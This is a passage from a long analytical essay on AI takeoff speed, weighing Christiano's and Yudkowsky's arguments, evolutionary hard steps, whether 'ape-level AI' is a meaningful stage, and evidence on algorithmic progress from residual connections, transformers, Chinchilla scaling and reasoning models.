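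Suppose a mind's usefulness for science equals its general ability, and one simple change multiplies that usefulness by ten. Evolution raises general ability from 1 to 100 without making the change, because science brings no advantage. When the change finally happens, usefulness jumps from 100 to 1,000. Developers who care about science make the change at the start, which raises usefulness from 1 to 10. Usefulness then climbs gradually from 10 to 1,000 as general ability grows from 1 to 100. The developers end up with the same mind as evolution did, and the change was just as simple, but their progress includes no jump from ape level to human level.

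Developers would still see a large leap if the change did nothing until general ability was high. If it works only above 50, usefulness will jump from 50 to 500 at that point, even if developers have been looking for the change. They would also see a large leap if they were slow to think of the change. If they discover it only when general ability has reached 100, their leap will be as large as evolution's.

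### Two questions about missed opportunities

In a 2020 essay, *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave a 50 percent chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. He gave a 30 percent chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to AI systems. In Ngo's reading, Christiano's argument needs both to be true, which has a 15 percent chance if the two are independent. But Ngo called all the numbers very rough, and he moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because he thought the argument covers a small part of what matters.

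By a simple change, Ngo meant one that moderately strong selection for early forms of culture could bring about in perhaps 100,000 years. He considered three explanations of why other animals lack language, teaching and reliable imitation:

| Main reason other animals lack advanced cultural skills | Ngo's credence | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| The skills aren't very useful without near-human general and social abilities | 40% | A leap is possible even if developers aim for usefulness |
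| The skills would be useful, but selection doesn't directly favour them | 45% | Developers could avoid the leap |
| The skills are too complex for animals without those other abilities | 15% | A leap is possible once the other abilities are in place |

The 40 percent explanation fits the threshold in copying reliability, which a species could cross with the help of other abilities or larger social groups. The 15 percent explanation would hold if, for example, babies learned language using general abilities that evolved earlier.

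Christiano's argument fits the 45 percent explanation best. Language is useless to a lone speaker, a speaker can lie, and a listener who benefits may never return the favour. Individuals may therefore gain little from the first steps towards culture. Ngo had doubts, because altruism faces similar obstacles and has evolved in many animals, often starting among relatives. He still thought it plausible that a few thousand years of strong selective breeding would give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

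On the second question, Ngo pointed out that researchers can ignore a good idea for years. Much of the field dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book about the limits of simple ones. Ngo also suspected that someone who had never seen cultural learning wouldn't have predicted that it would help chimpanzees enormously. Delay can make a discovery more disruptive, because if an insight multiplies what a given amount of computation can achieve, finding it ten years late means applying it to far more powerful computers.

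Developers may also fail to train for the skills they want. As Ngo notes, they often train a system on tasks that are easy to measure and hope other skills will follow, as with the language model GPT-3. A valuable skill that doesn't improve performance on those tasks could then go undeveloped, for much the same reason that culture did in apes.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought Ngo had misread the argument by asking whether people are better than evolution at spotting improvements. Shah thought the important difference was that evolution "wasn't trying" to produce culture or intelligence, whereas developers are. He compared evolution to a physics student who learns abstract algebra only when general relativity requires it, and learns it quickly because of years of related practice. The student's algebra improves suddenly while their physics improves steadily. It would be odd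 to say the student had been bad at finding ways to improve their algebra, since they were studying physics. Shah thought that even developers who searched as clumsily as evolution would make gradual progress if they kept judging their systems by usefulness.

Shah's reply restates Christiano's point more clearly, but it doesn't address changes that are useless until other abilities are in place. Developers who judge systems by usefulness have no reason to make such changes early. Ngo proposed a thought experiment that separates the two views, in which someone breeds monkeys for thousands of generations, always choosing those that seem to have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expected their progress to be much smoother than human evolution was, while Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a similar leap. No one can run this experiment, and neither had direct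 evidence about the result.

### Yudkowsky's answer to Christiano

Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the argument in September 2021. Yudkowsky granted that evolution had selected neither apes nor humans for general ability, and that progress should look at least somewhat different when developers aim for that ability. He even found it very plausible that AI would first become general while it was less sophisticated than the brains of our ape ancestors. But he didn't think this meant progress would be smooth.

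Evolution selected human brains for tasks such as chipping stone and outwitting other people, and people later used those brains to build nuclear power plants. Yudkowsky infers that a few extra genes made a huge range of new abilities possible at once. He takes this as proof that in some places one can "move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side", whatever evolution was selecting for at the time. In his view, developers who aim for general ability can stumble on such a place too.

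Yudkowsky accused Christiano of arguing from ignorance. He said Christiano had identified a difference between evolution and engineering, but hadn't worked out what path that difference would produce, and had then assumed that progress is smooth by default. Yudkowsky also denied that having 95 percent of a technology brings even 10 percent of its effect. He said nobody had launched a currency a year before Bitcoin that used nearly all of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

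Christiano replied that large leaps happen mostly where few people have been trying. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, improved so sharply on earlier programs partly because a large laboratory had entered a field of individual programmers. He expected companies to have spent enormous sums on AI and found most of the easy gains by the time it became transformative. He also argued that if one AI could go through an intelligence explosion in a day, a system built years earlier could have gone through one in a month, and would have finished first.

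This last argument works only if the speed of self-improvement changes gradually from one system to the next. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads to an average of 0.999 others but keeps growing if it leads to 1.001. A tiny difference between two AI systems could likewise determine whether an intelligence explosion happens. The chimpanzee comparison can't settle whether AI has a threshold like this, since apes and early humans had no way to redesign their own brains.

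Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find a bet on Codex, OpenAI's code-writing program. Christiano suggested that its value might quickly reach something under $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or leapt ahead within two. Coding assistants have far exceeded Christiano's figure. Doubling annually from $10 million in 2021 gives $160 million in 2025, but a single product, Cursor, passed $1 billion in annualized revenue late that year. The growth came through a series of improved models, which fits Christiano's general picture, but Yudkowsky's prediction was too broad for this to count against him.

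### Could luck have hidden a hard step?

Both sides of this debate rely on evolution's record to judge how hard human intelligence was to evolve. That record may be misleading, because observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, compare a universe in which most planets with life produce human-level intelligence with one in which only 1 in 10^1000 does. In either universe, every civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its planet. Bat sonar doesn't raise this problem. We could exist without it, so finding it on Earth is good evidence that it isn't extremely hard to evolve.

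Robin Hanson showed in 1998 how such luck would affect the timing of events. In his example, someone has one hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error. Without the time limit, the locks would take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Nearly everyone fails, but in the rare successful attempts, the 10-hour and 100-hour locks each take about 14 minutes on average. Each lock's chance of opening stays about the same throughout the hour. That chance is ten times lower for the harder lock, but this barely affects how long the lock takes in the attempts that succeed.

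A hard step is an evolutionary change that would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The origin of life and the first complex cells are common candidates. On planets where several hard steps all happened, they should be spread fairly evenly over the habitable period, with a similar interval left at the end. Earth has had life for about 3.8 billion years and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman infers from this that there were probably no more than seven hard steps, since more would usually have left a shorter habitable period at the end.

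If there were five hard steps in 5 billion years, the average interval between them would be about 830 million years. The chance that a particular interval lasted 6 million years or less is 1 − (1 − 0.0012)^5, or about 0.6 percent. For 50 million years, Yudkowsky's figure for the time since our ancestors were about as intelligent as mice, the chance is about 5 percent. He concludes that the time from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* is too short to be a plausible hard step, and that a hard step since the mouse-like ancestors is improbable but possible.

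This reasoning assumes that the wait for the step began only when our ancestors were ape-like. If other clever animals could have taken the same step, the wait began much earlier, and the last 6 million years need only contain the lucky change and the easy ones that followed. The same formula gives a wait of 100 million years a chance of about 10 percent, which is too high to ignore. Shulman thinks there has probably been no more than one hard step since the first primates, but he lists a hard step between animals such as monkeys or crows and humans as a major possibility.

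Other clever animals provide some evidence about the earlier steps toward human-level intelligence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved good memories and tool use. Crows and elephants also became clever separately from us. Shulman and Bostrom take this as evidence that such abilities aren't extremely hard to evolve from that shared ancestor, though it may have had an unusually lucky feature, such as nerve cells that work well in large brains. No other species reached human level, but this may be because the first to do so prevents others from following.

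How much luck we should suspect also depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Suppose a coin toss decides whether ten people or a thousand come into existence, with tails creating the thousand. On the *self-sampling assumption*, people should reason as if they were picked at random from everyone who exists, so their existence is no evidence about the coin. The *self-indication assumption* adds that their existence favours possibilities with more people, which makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads. Applied to evolution, the self-indication assumption almost rules out extreme luck, whatever the fossil record shows. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. The calculations about the timing of hard steps use the self-sampling assumption.

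A hard step on the human line would weaken the genetic-difference argument. Even a small genetic change might have taken extraordinary luck to evolve, if it required many mutations that were useless without one another. The known human-specific changes don't look like this, however.

A step that was truly hard for evolution need not stop engineers, who can design a wheel although evolution rarely produces one. Shulman adds that developers already have computers and don't need to reinvent multicellular life. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that confidence in engineers has to rest on evidence other than evolution, such as the record of AI research. Shulman suggests that if the hard steps all came long before apes, human-level AI might arrive soon after an AI as capable as a mouse or a chimpanzee, with little warning. This assumes that AI development goes through these stages in the same order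 as evolution.

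## Is "ape-level AI" a stage on the way to human-level AI?

AI hasn't gained abilities in the order that evolution produced them. Language models could write essays and solve equations before any robot could look after itself in a forest for a day, as every adult chimpanzee does. The genetic-difference argument starts from a machine with roughly a chimpanzee's general competence, and so far there hasn't been one. "Ape-level AI" could still mean something if it refers to how well a system learns rather than what it can do, but researchers have barely begun to measure learning ability in ways that apply to both animals and AI systems.

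### From mouse to Einstein

Yudkowsky often draws intelligence as a horizontal line. In his essay *My Childhood Role Model*, the mouse, the chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein all stand near the left end, and the line extends far to the right. Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts, so Yudkowsky thinks their brains are much more alike in design than the village idiot's and a chimpanzee's. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein belonged much farther to the right.

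The essay is about brain design and gives no dates, but readers read its diagram as a forecast. Scott Alexander describes this forecast in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, on the blog Slate Star Codex. If AI reached mouse level in 2020 and chimpanzee level in 2030, it might reach an average person's level on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day.

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, thinks the similarity of human brains is poor evidence that AI will cross the range of human ability quickly. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), she imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike but have very different top speeds. A slow one may only have a broken fuel tank, which a mechanic can fix in an afternoon. Someone building a car from scratch, who has just got it to move at two miles an hour, is still a very long way from a rocket car. Harmful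 mutations could likewise make some people much less capable thinkers than others with the same basic brain design. The range of human ability would then reflect how much damage that design can suffer, and would be little evidence of how hard the design is to improve.

AI took decades to progress from beginner to expert level in several games. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by AI Impacts, counts about 49 years from a 1957 program that played like a beginner to Rybka, which in 2006 had a higher rating than any human has ever reached. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) gives a figure of more than 30 years, and AI Impacts (2020) gives the same for draughts. It also estimates that programs took about 20 years to get from beginner to high professional level at the video game StarCraft. Programs crossed the human range much faster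 in classifying photographs. According to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), they took over 14 years to match an untrained person, but only three more to match a trained one.

The 1957 chess program was apparently also the first that could play a complete game. If so, chess programs started inside the human range and never had an ape stage, although AI Impacts warns that the early ratings are unreliable.

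In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015), Grace argues that if AI crosses the human range slowly in many narrow skills, and at a different time in each, combining those skills wouldn't usually produce a sudden jump in overall ability. But she gives a reason why general AI might move faster. Doubling a chess program's hardware adds 30 to 60 points to its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. From the correlation between brain size and intelligence, she very roughly estimates that doubling a human brain would add about 300 points. That estimate assumes that bigger brains cause higher intelligence, which may be wrong.

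Alexander suggests that the range of human intelligence may be enormous. He imagines a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that started from zero and gained four points a year would take five years to reach the chimpanzee, another seven and a half to reach the village idiot, and another 37 and a half to reach Einstein. The scores are invented, but brain volume gives them slight support. In one sample of 46 men, brain volumes ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzees have 275 to 500. The gap between the smallest and largest human brains in the sample was therefore almost as big as the gap between a large chimpanzee brain and the smallest human one.

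Alexander was also puzzled that machines so often perform in the human range overall on a task when they are far better than people at some parts of it and far worse at others. One reader answered that people only hold contests where both sides have a chance, so nobody pits humans against computers at compiling spreadsheets or charming voters.

In 2025 Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had underestimated how long AI would take to get from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein. He added that this was still less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year history, and that models had arguably reached the lower level only with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1, both released in 2024. On that dating, between two and two and a half years passed before Alpöge released the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, in November 2026. AI therefore crossed this gap far faster in mathematics than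 in chess, though it took years rather than a day.

### An uneven ape

A single scale also requires each animal to have one position on it, and chimpanzees don't fit that well. The most famous example is short-term memory. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa taught six chimpanzees the order of the numerals 1 to 9 (*Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, 2007). In the hardest test, five numerals flashed up at random places on a touchscreen and then turned into white squares. The chimpanzee had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. Random guessing would succeed once in 120 tries.

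A young male chimpanzee called Ayumu got about 79 percent right even when the numerals appeared for only 210 milliseconds, too briefly for him to look around the screen. None of nine university students came close. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have better memory of this kind than human adults. But Ayumu had practised for many sessions and the students had had no practice. *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009) reports that two people both matched Ayumu's accuracy after practising.

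That removes the evidence that chimpanzees are better, but a tie with practised adults is still surprising for an animal so far below the village idiot on Yudkowsky's line. The tie may reflect Ayumu's individual talent, since his mother, Ai, scored below the student average. *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* later found that chimpanzees did worse with longer lists even when the numerals stayed visible, so some of their mistakes came from difficulty with the number sequence rather than from forgetting.

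Other memory tests have produced different results. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022) reviewed the experiments in *On the working memory of humans and great apes* and concluded that a chimpanzee can keep about two items, give or take one, in mind while working with them, compared with about seven for an adult human. They put chimpanzees level with children of four or five. According to the University of St Andrews' *New study on chimpanzee working memory*, a team including Christoph Völter found chimpanzees similar to seven-year-olds on a search task that needs little training. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Chimpanzees' working memory similar to ours* adds that the chimpanzees, unlike people, didn't use search strategies to make the task easier.

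Apes also do well with tools and fairly well at some kinds of social reasoning. Read and colleagues list experiments in which apes saved tools for later use, took account of what another individual could see, and perhaps recognised that a person held a false belief. In Herrmann's tests, chimpanzees did better than toddlers at using a stick as a tool but much worse at social learning.

Apes fall furthest behind humans in language. *The gradual coevolution of syntactic combinatorics and categorization* reports that trained animals typically learn no more than 100 to 200 word-like items, while human languages have tens of thousands of words. A chimpanzee called Nim combined signs in less varied ways than two-year-olds combine words, according to *The mystery of language evolution*.

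Apes understand more language than they can produce. Researchers gave the bonobo Kanzi 660 spoken commands, including 20 pairs that differed mainly in word order, such as pouring Coke into lemonade and pouring lemonade into Coke. They judged 31 of those 40 responses correct. Clive Wynne called the scoring unreasonably generous. For example, when Kanzi was told to pour juice in an egg, he sniffed the bowl, shook it, and needed several more prompts. Schoenemann (2022), in *Evidence of Grammatical Knowledge in Apes*, replies that hesitation matters less than whether Kanzi got the order backwards. By his count, Kanzi understood both commands in 14 of the 20 pairs, compared with about five expected from someone who knew the words but guessed the order each time.

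In *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo* (2026), Bastos and Krupenye found that Kanzi could keep track of imaginary juice that an experimenter "poured" between containers. Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend* points out that Kanzi only followed a game people had started, whereas two-year-olds pretend to drink from empty cups of their own accord.

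An ape therefore produces language no better than a toddler does, performs like a child of four to seven on most memory tests, and perhaps matches a practised adult on one of them. An average of these levels would depend on the choice of tests, and an engineer couldn't use it as a design target.

### AI systems on animal tests

Some researchers have tried to compare AI with animals directly. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) introduced a simulated 3D arena in which an AI system controls a ball and looks for food, with tasks that copy laboratory experiments on animals. The designers hoped it would help separate abilities that go together in animals but may not in machines. That year, more than 60 entrants competed on 900 tasks they hadn't seen before. The easiest involved moving towards visible food, and the hardest required using tools or understanding that things still exist when they are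 out of sight (object permanence). *Articulated Animal AI* (2024) reports that even the best entries did much worse than a child on everything except finding food, judging quantities and a category called internal modelling.

Language models did poorly in the same arena. Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, let Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro steer the ball on 40 of the tasks. Each model saw a picture and wrote short commands to move or turn. Children aged six to ten, who had done the same 40 tasks in an earlier study, outperformed all three models. The set-up was somewhat unfair to the models, which saw nothing while their commands were running. All three are also more than two years old, and their successors may do much better.

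More recent tests still find weaknesses in how models reason about physical objects. In *PhysTool-Bench*, which *Beyond APIs* (2026) introduced in June, a model must list the tools in a scene, then choose the ones a job needs and put them in order of use. The thirteen models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, often failed to work out which object would do the job even when they recognised what was in the picture. The similarly named *PhysToolBench* (2025) also tests whether models can tell when a tool is too damaged to use, and whether they can improvise when there is no proper tool. *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) describes this sort of improvisation, such as cutting parcel tape with the serrated edge of a key, as still difficult for current models. Wild chimpanzees routinely improvise tools, for instance by stripping a twig to fish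 for termites.

Object permanence remains a problem for programs that generate video, but developers can train for it. In September, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) released a 300-question test and 1.5 million training examples with their paper *Training Object Permanence in World Models*. A model they trained on those examples got the best results in its category. If developers can add one animal skill at a time with a suitable dataset, AI systems will probably acquire such skills in whatever order someone finds them worth adding.

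None of these studies tested apes, and an ape couldn't do most of the tasks because the instructions are in words. The results therefore can't show whether a particular model is above or below a chimpanzee overall. They do show that AI systems reached advanced mathematics without first mastering objects and tools, which is the reverse of the order that the line from mouse to Einstein suggests.

### Could "ape-level" mean learning ability?

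Someone defending the genetic-difference argument can accept all this and reply that lists of skills are the wrong way to measure intelligence. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", roughly the ability to achieve goals in many fields without wasting effort. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue had no such breadth and could only play chess. On this view, an ape-level AI would learn new things about as quickly and as widely as an ape does, whatever it already knew. Language models might then be mediocre learners that seem highly capable because they were trained on so much text.

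This is a better definition, because the genetic-difference argument is about learning algorithms, not learned content. There is also good evidence that AI systems need a lot of data. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. A child has heard or read perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, so the model was trained on about 100,000 times as many.

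But a system that learns from less data doesn't necessarily learn like an ape, because learning ability may be as uneven as skill. BabyLM, an annual research contest, limits entrants to 100 million words, roughly as many as a child hears, though they can reuse the same text. The better entries can tell most grammatical English sentences from ungrammatical ones. The bonobo Kanzi heard English from infancy and learned a little of its word order. The tests differ, but a small network seems to learn more grammar from that many words than any ape has. Apes are probably far better at learning about physical objects.

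Developers have also had little reason to make their systems learn from less data. A person improves much more from a thousand games of Go than a game-playing program does, but a program can easily play millions of games against itself. The networks in such programs are also small, and larger networks generally learn more from the same number of examples. Scaling up could therefore close some of the gap between AI systems and animals without any new learning algorithm.

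A language model can rank above or below an ape in learning ability, depending on when we say learning starts. A newborn chimpanzee begins with a brain that evolution has shaped over hundreds of millions of years. We could compare the model's training to that evolution or to a childhood, and neither comparison is obviously wrong. Under the first, the model learns quickly, since it can often pick up a new rule from a few examples in its prompt. Under the second, it learns extremely slowly.

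A reasonable test would give apes, children and AI systems the same unfamiliar problems of many kinds without instructions, reward correct choices, and count the attempts each needs to succeed reliably. If those that learned one kind quickly also learned the others quickly, a single scale of learning ability would make sense. *CheeseBench* (2026) does something similar with rodents instead of apes. Language models receive only a numerical reward, and each task follows a published rodent experiment, with an approximate animal score for comparison. One difficulty is that a model's training data may include descriptions of the experiments. Another is that practice could mislead people about a machine's ability, as it did about Ayumu's.

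"Ape-level learning" is a coherent idea, but we can't put a number on it until there are results of this kind for apes. Without that number, a developer can't tell whether a system is approaching the stage, has reached it or passed it years ago.

### What an ape-level system would be worth

Based on his changing selection pressures argument, Paul Christiano expects that an ape-level AI would have a decent fraction of the value of a human-level system, because developers would train it to be useful from the start. Chimpanzees, by contrast, contribute almost nothing to an economy. Christiano has even called it conceivable that a mind only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would outcompete people at both.

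A writer at MIRI accepted this premise but drew a less reassuring conclusion. If animals and people are both badly suited to research, the writer argued, AI could transform the world sooner than a comparison with human brains suggests, and "human-level" is a poor name for the threshold at which it would do so. Whether AI reaches that threshold through a few large discoveries or many small ones is a separate question.

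Something close to Christiano's useful ape may already exist. By a very rough count, large language models have 10 to 100 times fewer connections than a human brain. A chimpanzee has about a third as many neurons as a person, so if its neurons have a similar number of connections each, these models also have fewer connections than a chimpanzee's brain. A connection in a network isn't equivalent to a synapse, so the comparison could be badly off. But if capacity is what counts, AI systems with no more capacity than an ape have been doing paid work for years, and businesses noticed them long before AI could match the best human experts.

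Byrnes would object that language models are the wrong class of algorithm, so their history is weak evidence about the brain-like system he expects, which is still hypothetical. An early version of that system might well learn about as well as an ape and then improve very quickly. But its developers would presumably give it text, code and commercially valuable problems rather than an ape's environment, so it would probably resemble an unreliable research assistant more than an ape.

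## Have small algorithmic changes produced large jumps in machine learning?

Small changes to learning algorithms have repeatedly made AI systems much better, and one of the most useful of these takes four characters of code. But the biggest gains appeared only with large amounts of computation, data or earlier training. No single change has taken an AI system from roughly an ape's general competence to a person's.

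### Four characters of code

In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft were training image-recognition networks, which pass a picture through a series of layers. A network with 56 layers made more errors than one with 20, even on the pictures it had trained on. This was odd because extra layers ought to help. At worst, the deeper network could have copied the shallower one and let its extra layers pass everything through unchanged, but gradient descent didn't reach that solution.

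He's team added a residual connection, which adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output. Without some standard steps, the change looks like this in the programming language Python:

```python
# before
def block(x):
    return relu(layer2(relu(layer1(x))))

# after
def block(x):
    return relu(x + layer2(relu(layer1(x))))
```

The function `relu` replaces negative numbers with zero. The edit inserts `x + `, which is 32 bits, about as many as it takes to describe the mutation that causes most short-limbed dwarfism. After the edit, a block whose adjustable numbers are close to zero passes its input on almost unchanged, so training can easily find a solution at least as good as a shallower network's.

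Adding residual connections to an ordinary 34-layer network reduced the error rate of its first guesses on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, from 28.5 percent to 25.0 percent, with practically the same computation. Training either version took roughly 3 × 10^18 operations, less than a hundred-millionth of the number used to train Grok 4. The connections made almost no difference to accuracy in 18-layer networks, but they became more valuable as networks got deeper, and nearly all large language models now use them.

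The 32 bits are a conditional description length, since the edit is useless without the rest of the network, the training program and over a million labelled photographs. The idea of carrying information forward by addition also took a long time to reach deep image networks. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a 1997 design for sequences such as text, already used it.

### Measuring a better method

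*Algorithmic progress* means gains in AI performance from better methods at a fixed amount of computation. Error rates on different tests are hard to compare, so researchers usually measure this progress by how much less computation a new method needs to reach the same score. If an old method needs 10^20 operations and a new one needs 10^19, the improvement is tenfold.

The best-known estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. Ho's team started from a formula that relates the loss *L* to the number of adjustable numbers in the network, *N*, and the number of tokens in its training text, *D*:

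*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the loss that remains however large the network and its training text are, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other letters are constants that the team estimated from data. To account for better methods, the team treated each network and its training text as larger the later the model appeared, so a 2020 model could perform like a bigger model from 2015.

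Ho and colleagues studied 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months in the preprint and a 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months in the published version. The researchers also found that growth in computation contributed more to progress than better algorithms did.

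Ho's main formula assumes a smooth trend, so it can't show whether the progress came from hundreds of improvements or from two or three, even though a steady halving time looks like the result of many small discoveries.

### The transformer against the LSTM

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and stores what it has read in a fixed-size memory. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, can directly access any earlier token. It can also process all the tokens in a training text at once, which suits graphics chips because they do thousands of calculations in parallel.

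The transformer took more new code than the residual connection, but still not much. Andrej Karpathy's teaching program nanoGPT defines a whole transformer language model in about 300 lines. At 40 characters a line, that is about 12 kilobytes, less than half the size of the 10,000 selected genetic changes.

Google's 2017 paper "Attention Is All You Need" compared the transformer with existing systems for translating English into German. An LSTM system trained with 2.3 × 10^19 operations scored 24.6 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. A transformer trained with the same amount of computation scored 28.4, and a smaller one scored 27.3 with a seventh of the computation. This was a large gain for the field, but the result was a better translation program rather than a general intelligence.

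The transformer's advantage has grown since then because developers train much larger models. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes on the same kind of text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target for the loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extended these trends to estimate an advantage of about 77 times at 2017 levels of computation and 352 times at 2023 levels.

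Gundlach's team also removed other popular improvements from a small transformer one at a time, including ways of encoding word order and of keeping numbers in a manageable range. Most had provided a gain of less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching from LSTMs, gives a predicted total of 21.7 times, but the combined changes produced a gain of only 7.9 times.

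The team's reconstructed total for 2012 to 2023 is a 3,360-fold gain. The transformer accounts for 72 percent of this on a logarithmic scale, where equal multiplications count equally. Ho's trend implies a 22,000-fold gain, which is 6.5 times larger. Better data or untested improvements could explain the difference.

The 352 figure is much less certain than the 29 figure. The largest network in these experiments had 29 million adjustable numbers, thousands of times fewer than a leading model, so a small error in the trend would greatly change the result at 2023 scale. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

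### Why a small experiment can miss a large gain

Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as a power of the computation *C*. For an old method it is *A* × *C*^−*a*, and for a new one it is *B* × *C*^−*b*. Setting the two losses equal gives the factor by which the old method needs more computation than the new one:

(*A*/*B*)^(1/*a*) × *C*^(*b*/*a* − 1)

If the exponents *a* and *b* are equal, the second part is always 1, so the advantage is the same at every scale. If *b* is larger, the advantage grows without limit as computation increases.

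For example, if *a* = 0.08 and *b* = 0.10, and the two methods perform equally well at 10^15 operations, the factor is (*C*/10^15)^0.25.

| Computation used by the new method | Extra computation the old method needs | Reduction in removable loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.8 times | 5% |
| 10^19 | 10 times | 17% |
| 10^23 | 100 times | 31% |
| 10^27 | 1,000 times | 42% |

A researcher testing the new method at 10^16 operations would see a gain of less than a factor of two and might reasonably consider it one of dozens of minor tweaks. Below 10^15 operations, the new method would look worse than the old one. The code is identical in every row, so the gain depends on the amount of computation as well as the edit. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on computation could therefore make important methods harder to discover as well as less useful.

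This kind of gain is a poor model for the step from ape to human, because brains didn't grow enough. By the earlier estimate, a human brain has about 7.5 times as many neuron-years of learning before it matures as a chimpanzee's. With the exponents in the table, a 7.5-fold increase in scale makes the better method's advantage only about 1.65 times larger. Neuron-years aren't the same as computation, but 7.5-fold is far smaller than the 100-billion-fold range in the table. If a change to the learning algorithm explains most of the human advantage, it probably made a large difference at nearly the same scale.

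Algorithmic gains that grow with scale also affect forecasts of an intelligence explosion. If AI systems improved algorithms much faster than companies could add chips, new methods would have to run on roughly the existing amount of computation, where these gains would be smaller than at larger scales. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but expects the effect to be small, because companies probably compare each new model with methods only a year or so old. In his invented example, a company's new methods reduce the computation needed by a factor of about 3.3 at the new model's scale and 2.5 at the previous model's scale.

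### Two numbers in a settings file

Training a transformer takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters in the network and *D* is the number of tokens of training text. A developer with a fixed amount of computation can therefore train a big network on less text or a smaller one on more. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase in computation into a bigger network. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the network and the text should grow in equal proportion.

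They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion adjustable numbers, on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Training each model took between 5 and 6 × 10^23 operations, but Chinchilla scored about 67.5 percent on a broad set of exam questions, compared with 60 percent for Gopher. Ho and colleagues estimate that the corrected rule reduces the computation needed by a factor of two to four at the scale of leading models, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate a factor of 3.7 for 2023.

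The edit changes little more than *N* and *D* in a settings file, which takes a few bytes. DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find the right values. The two rules give similar results in small training runs and diverge in large ones, so finding the mistake required large runs. This is a particularly clear example of a change that takes very little information to describe but a lot of compute to find. The edit also corrected an error, which developers can gain from only once.

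### Teaching models to reason

The most sudden recent gain came from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts. A model writes a long solution to a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes similar solutions more likely if the answer is right. The Chinese company DeepSeek scored each attempt against the average for the same problem. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25, before adjusting for how much the scores vary.

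OpenAI announced o1, its first model of this kind, in September 2024. It solved 74 percent of the problems in a difficult American high-school mathematics contest on a single try, while GPT-4o solved 12 percent. OpenAI didn't publish how much computation the extra training took. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone had raised the score of a first version of its R1 model on the same contest from 15.6 to 71 percent. That training took about 100,000 hours of chip time, less than 4 percent of the 2.8 million hours used to train the underlying model.

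The gain extended across many tests. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss before reinforcement learning, but scored 127 and 149 on an index that combines many tests. Epoch AI, which compiles the index, lists o3 at 147. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models improved performance as much as using about ten times the computation in initial training would have. Reasoning models cost more to run because they write much longer answers.

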